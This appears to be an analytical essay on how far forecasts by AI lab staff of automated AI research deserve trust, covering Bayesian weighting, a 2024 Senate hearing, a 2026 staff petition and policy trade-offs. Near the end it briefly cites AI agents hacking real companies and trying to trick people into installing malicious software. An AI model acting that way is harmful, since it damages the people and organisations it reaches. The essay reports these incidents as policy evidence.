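| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
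| 1,334 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between respondents' errors, no number of respondents can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, independent forecasters. The poll still measures its respondents' views very precisely, but it predicts what AI will do much less precisely.

By the same arithmetic, going from 10 respondents at one lab to 1,334 adds the equivalent of only 0.6 of an independent forecaster. One outsider who is just as accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, adds the equivalent of a full one, provided the outsider's answer is properly weighted instead of counted as one vote among 1,335.

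Polls at other labs would also help. If the other four labs ran polls as large as Anthropic's, and errors had a correlation of 0.3 within each lab but only 0.1 between labs, the five polls together would be as informative as about seven independent forecasters, roughly twice as many as Anthropic's poll alone. The correlation between labs could easily be higher, because staff at all of them look at METR's charts.

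Outside forecasters aren't independent of one another either. In its post on Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research thanks Ajeya Cotra of METR, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. Kokotajlo moved his median in August 2025 largely because he agreed with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Similar dates from METR, Redwood and the AI Futures Project therefore count as fewer than three separate opinions.

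### How much weight staff claims deserved

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, noted that some lab researchers they respected were "doubling down", in public and in private, on earlier dates for automation than their own. They gave these claims little weight because many other researchers expected later dates, but thought the claims "count for something". In a footnote, they argued that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder (AC) by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't arrive by then, so the fact that some people do expect it must be some evidence that it will.

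That some lab staff expect AC by 2029 is only very weak evidence that it will arrive by then. Labs employ thousands of people, so some would probably expect AC by 2029 even if it were decades away. If the chance of finding at least a few such people is 99.9% when AC is coming by 2029 and 95% when it isn't, finding them raises a forecaster's probability from 30% to only 31%, while finding none would cut it to under 1%. The share of staff who expect an early date, and whether that share is growing, would be much more informative.

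Mowshowitz thinks forecasters gave lab staff far too little weight. When METR published its report on Anthropic, he wrote that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, and that anyone who now changed their forecast a lot had made a mistake earlier. In a later blog post, he asked whether people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace. He also noted that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had reached similar dates by extending Anthropic's own automation data, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

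How much a claim should move a forecaster depends on how much more likely people are to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that automated AI research will arrive by the end of 2028. Suppose also that lab staff are 90% likely to report a dramatic speed-up if it will arrive by then, and 60% likely to do so if it won't, because believers join labs, colleagues reinforce one another and staff who own shares have a financial reason to be optimistic. The report is then 1.5 times as likely if automation will arrive by 2028, so the forecaster's odds go from 30:70 to 45:70, a probability of 39%.

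Suppose instead that an outside team examines the company's data and reports that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If such a report is 60% likely when automation is near and 15% likely when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the forecaster's odds from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of 63%. If the staff claims and the outside check were independent, together they would raise the probability to 72%. But METR interviewed staff and worked closely with two of them, so the sources overlap and the combined figure should be lower.

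METR's report deserves the higher ratio partly because METR could test other explanations, which an employee who notices work going faster can't easily do. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says METR concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. KSL notes that METR has evaluated the labs' models for years, so it isn't entirely separate from them. But it had not expected to find a large acceleration, and it could have reported that there wasn't one.

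For the same reason, a large change of mind doesn't prove an earlier mistake. In the example, the forecaster should give such a report from the outside team a probability of about 29%. The forecast rises to 63% if the report comes and falls to about 17% if it doesn't. Moving to 63% before the report, on the staff's word alone, would have meant treating a claim with a ratio of 1.5 as if its ratio were 4.

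To defend his charge, Mowshowitz would have to show that staff rarely make such claims when automation is far off, and their record doesn't support that. Amodei was wrong in 2025 about how soon AI would write 90% of code. Redwood gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, though it credited the company for making a prediction at all. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also overestimated how much AI helped programmers in early 2025. It says its estimate was too high because METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had not yet come out, and it thinks the benefit reached that level only late in the year. In May 2026, months before Mowshowitz's complaint, METR discounted an Anthropic staff survey.

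Relying on the staff's own reports would not have produced the new dates anyway. Of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in November, the one based on staff reports gave the latest date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). That date, mid-2028, is only about half a year earlier than Kokotajlo's August median. The group warned that even that date might be too early because self-reports "may be too bullish", though the method also leaves out further acceleration from automation.

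Mowshowitz has a better case for Anthropic's official documents. In its system cards, the company had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and then at 1.7, before METR reported. Rodriguez explains that by the time AI doubles the pace of progress, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development. A claim that brings a company closer to expensive obligations is much less likely to be empty than an answer to a casual Slack poll.

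The first of these cards should already have changed Kokotajlo's forecast considerably, because in August he thought a speed-up of 1.7 by November very unlikely. The group publishes updates about once a quarter and released none between the cards and METR's report, so readers can't tell how much the authors had already changed their forecasts in private.

Mowshowitz says he made his own major revisions before METR's report, and he worries that others are now overreacting to it. He still thinks SAR in 2027 is less likely than the AI Futures authors do, and he thinks they should have listened sooner.

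## How insiders' timelines are used in policy and public argument

Mowshowitz was criticising forecasters, but lab staff, campaigners and journalists make a similar case to governments. They argue that people inside the labs see evidence nobody else can, report truthfully what it shows, and broadly agree that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers. They conclude that governments should plan for the dates that staff give.

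Arguments that base policy on insiders' timelines can fail at several points. Staff see more than outsiders, but much of what they see concerns how they work now, which is weak evidence of when AI could replace them. Honest staff may still leave things out because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Staff who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree by ten years about when the danger will arrive. Even accurate dates aren't enough to decide what a government should do, since that also depends on the consequences of preparing too early or too late.

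### The Senate hearing of September 2024

In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". One witness, William Saunders, had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and had resigned that February, according to TechTarget. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which covers much more than automated AI research.

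The weak point of the argument from his testimony is that it relies on insiders having special evidence. To support the date, Saunders cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, which had reached gold-medal standard in a computing competition he had trained for as a schoolboy. The announcement was public, and he had left the company seven months before it. His inside knowledge was about security. He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. Senators had good reason to take his word on that because he was describing something he had seen, but his date was an informed opinion.

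The date also sounds nearer than Saunders's forecast may have been. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him as seeing "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% chance over three years puts the median almost 20 years away, or about 2044 counting from the hearing. Saunders said "at least", so his median may have been much earlier, but readers can't infer it from "as little as three years". An article in TIME then used the three years, without the 10%, to urge policymakers to act.

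Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and later led the Georgetown workshop report on automating AI research, described insiders' timelines in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024). She wrote that many scientists and engineers at the companies thought human-level AI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it would take only one to three. She added that experts "disagree wildly" and that no neutral method exists for settling the matter. Her case for acting required only a real possibility of human-level AI within a decade or two, so it would hold even if the shortest estimates turned out to be wrong.

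Senator Josh Hawley asked her whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, she answered that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. This was more useful than a date because senators could see how much of her worry depended on a forecast she could not vouch for.

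The other two witnesses had worked on responsible AI at Meta and Google. In their opening statements, they discussed election interference, transparency and documentation, and neither forecast AGI. All four witnesses wanted more government oversight, so the hearing supports the claim that insiders agree, but only about policy.

### A petition without a date

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) notes that they want these tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". The statement's only sentence about timing is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It gives no year or probability, and it describes the companies' belief,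 which a signer need not share.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei, Clark and several other Anthropic founders. Signers also included a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a count from that evening that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

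| Employer | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure seems to compare signers from the whole company with the staff of Google DeepMind alone, so the share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably lower. The large majority of staff at every lab had not signed. Some may have disagreed, and others may have worried about their jobs or not seen the petition in its first hours.

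Mowshowitz thinks the petition shows "unmistakably" that many lab employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. But he also praises its wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or believing that the time to act had come. If so, a signature is poor evidence that the signer held either view. For example, someone whose median forecast is 2045 could sign because international agreements take a long time to negotiate.

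The signers' comments vary a lot. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping at all. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, came closest to giving a date when he wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, though he was reporting other people's views.

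Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the statement sound more urgent. It describes a "chilling consensus" that the pace of progress "may soon demand a slowdown", but signers had agreed only that society "may need the option". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could destroy civilisation, objected that the statement was still "softpedaling" the danger. But he liked the sentence about automating AI research and was heartened that so many people had agreed to it.

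The petition is good evidence for the more modest claim that more than a thousand people at the labs, some of them in charge of research, think automated AI research is likely enough to prepare for. That may be all a legislator needs. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, and that public statements from credible people give them cover to act. Another reader was less hopeful and recalled that the physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence on policy.

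### Amodei's essay and the joint paper

Readers must take more on trust in Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 than in the petition. ETV Bharat quotes him as urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that recursive self-improvement was already the main force behind recent advances, but outsiders could not then check this against Anthropic's records.

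He defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By this definition, it has begun. His co-founder Clark forecast "full RSI" for 2027, but Clark meant AI that needs no human help. A legislator who heard both men could easily conclude that Anthropic's leaders disagreed about whether a milestone had passed.

Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs as a partial remedy for the trust problem, and named METR as a suitable candidate. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones, though the company still decides how much they see.

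The joint paper by Chan and colleagues also appeared in September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Most of the 22 work at universities and policy institutes, so it would be misleading to present the paper as the labs and the field's elders agreeing on a date. At least four have a role at a frontier lab: Pachocki, Clark, Korinek, and Dawn Song, whom the paper lists under Berkeley and the petition lists as a vice-president at Meta.

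They forecast that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development "within a few years, and possibly all of it". They say people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously, which is a weaker claim than expecting it. They mention mid-2028 only as the result of "tentative extrapolations" for projects that take months.

A note at the end explains that the mid-2028 estimate comes from METR's public time horizons, which the paper takes to have doubled about every three months since 2024. Anyone could have produced the estimate from METR's chart without lab secrets, and having Pachocki and Clark as co-authors doesn't make the chart more reliable.

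The note also refers readers to *AI 2027*, which relied on METR's trend too, so an official shouldn't count the chart, the scenario and the paper as three separate sources.

Chan and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that governments should start by getting more information. They say much of the data needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely exists only inside the companies. They want standard reports on, for example, how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. The argument for collecting this data doesn't depend on the 2028 forecast being right.

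Insiders also briefed the UN Security Council and Congress, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI in October 2026. Unlike readers of an essay or petition, the audience at a hearing can ask what a witness means. When Hawley questioned Toner, she stated the condition on which her concern depended, which she might have left out of a written statement.

State legislators have shown that it is possible to argue for regulation without forecasts. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of three such laws, opens with things that AI agents had recently done, such as hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Opponents can dispute how serious these incidents were, but they can't argue that such incidents might never happen.

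### The contact nobody can check

Patel's unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to beat human researchers at AI research within nine months, citing information from inside the company. EconoTimes points out that the contact described no model or evaluation. Listeners could assess the forecast only by the contact's employer and Patel's judgement that the person was worth quoting.

This is a pure appeal to insider authority, so it rests entirely on trust. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contact trains models or sells them, or whether the contact owns shares, and they cannot compare the forecast with the contact's earlier ones. If AI has not beaten human researchers by mid-2027, Patel's is the only reputation that might suffer.

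It is also unclear how many of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees share the view, and a podcaster who hears several forecasts has an incentive to repeat the most striking one.

Anonymous views can still be useful evidence. Field and colleagues withheld their interviewees' names, but they knew their identities, asked all of them about the same topics and published the range of answers, including the unremarkable ones. Staff may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Saunders attached to his testimony, current and former lab employees wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation.

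Patel could have made the claim much more useful without exposing anyone. He could have given the contact's type of job, a definition of "beating", a probability, and the number of other people at Anthropic he had asked.

### Reasons to discount insiders

The most common objection is that lab staff profit from dramatic forecasts. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public within weeks of METR's report, and a company may attract more investors if they expect its AI to replace researchers soon. Toner complained in 2024 that people in policy circles often dismissed talk of AGI as a marketing ploy.

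Calls for regulation can also serve a company's interests. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the petition came days after the same labs had championed openness. Anthropic was an exception, as Simon Willison reports that it did not sign the statement in favour of open models. In its own published position, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on another model's output. Such a crackdown might well make the world safer, and it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

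Defenders of the insiders reply that staff who ask for a slowdown are arguing against their employers' interest. This has some support, since Toner told the senators that people at several companies had said things to her like "please help us slow down". But the petition's signers asked for a mechanism that would apply to everyone, not for their own employers to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. A lab with a six-month lead would lose it by stopping alone for six months, but if all labs stopped together, it would keep the lead and save the cost of racing. A leading company that supports a joint slowdown therefore gives up much less than it appears to.

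Signing may still have been risky for some individuals, and nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names. But taking a risk, as the former employees who gave up shares also did, shows that people are sincere without showing that their dates are right.

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An official could support this and still accept that automated AI researchers will arrive in 2028, on the grounds that companies understand their systems better than regulators do and have enough to lose from a disaster to be careful. The petition is awkward for this view, because its signers say that competition prevents each company from slowing down alone. If they are right, self-interest won't make companies as careful as the administration expects. Officials who think lab staff exaggerate for money also have little reason to trust the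 labs to supervise themselves.

Some sceptical researchers doubt that what staff see is a good guide to what will happen, whatever the staff's motives. Mother Jones reports their argument that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. It also quotes a sceptic who thought METR's public report on Anthropic was "missing too much" to be convincing. Narayanan doubts that full automation would cause a sudden jump, so even a correct date for it would not sway him much.

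### Insiders on the other side

People who think the alarm is premature also quote insiders. Karpathy's forecast of a decade carries the same kind of authority as Saunders's three years, and so does LeCun's view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Both claims need as much scrutiny as forecasts of early dates, since Karpathy made his before coding agents improved and LeCun's company sells an alternative to language models.

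Alarming quotations can also leave out the forecaster's uncertainty. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In a forecast they had just published, he and Lifland put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 at somewhat more than 50%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Someone who read only the quotation would probably guess a much higher figure.

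### How an official could use insider testimony

An official could start by asking staff about the present, which is what they know best. Georgetown's workshop report, by Toner and colleagues, rates lab researchers' impressions among the indicators that are especially valuable and easy to collect now, but warns that impressions can mislead. Researchers can say which parts of their work still need a person and how that has changed since the previous model. An official who asks several people in the same role at different companies can see whether their answers match.

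Officials who ask witnesses about the future should name a milestone, a date and a condition, as a good staff survey would, and ask for a probability. Saunders would then have given a probability with his "as little as three years." Witnesses should also say which parts of their answers rest on what they saw at work and which on public trends such as METR's. If officials ask the same people the same question a year later, they will see any change of mind.

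Some answers can be checked against company records. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments that AI designed with that used for experiments that people designed, since this shows how far managers trust AI's judgement. They also suggest tracking how far a lab's internal models are ahead of those it sells. Companies may choose what to share in order to attract investment, so voluntary answers aren't enough. But Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants with government experience found companies quite willing to share information informally, and they warn that strict legal duties could put company lawyers in charge of what officials hear. Invited testimony and informal requests are therefore worth keeping alongside formal reports.

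Staff who contradict their employers also need protection. Most whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model may be legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, added protection designed for lab employees.

Outside evaluators can check what staff say, though officials should ask about the evaluators' own ties to the labs. Mother Jones reports that one of the METR study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw. It said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, but that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

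How reliable insiders' timelines need to be depends on the policy an official wants to base on them. As an invented example, suppose reporting rules would cost $1 billion and a slowdown would cost $50 billion. If AI research is automated by the end of 2028, the rules would prevent $20 billion of harm and the slowdown would prevent $100 billion. If automation comes later, neither would bring any benefit.

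| Chance of automation by the end of 2028 | Expected benefit of reporting rules (cost $1 billion) | Expected benefit of a slowdown (cost $50 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The reporting rules are justified at any chance above 5%, so an official can adopt them without deciding whether the insiders are right. The slowdown is justified only above 50%, so that decision depends on whether the official accepts an insider's 60% or an outsider's 20%. Staff testimony alone is too weak a basis for choosing between the two estimates, but the reports would give officials better evidence.
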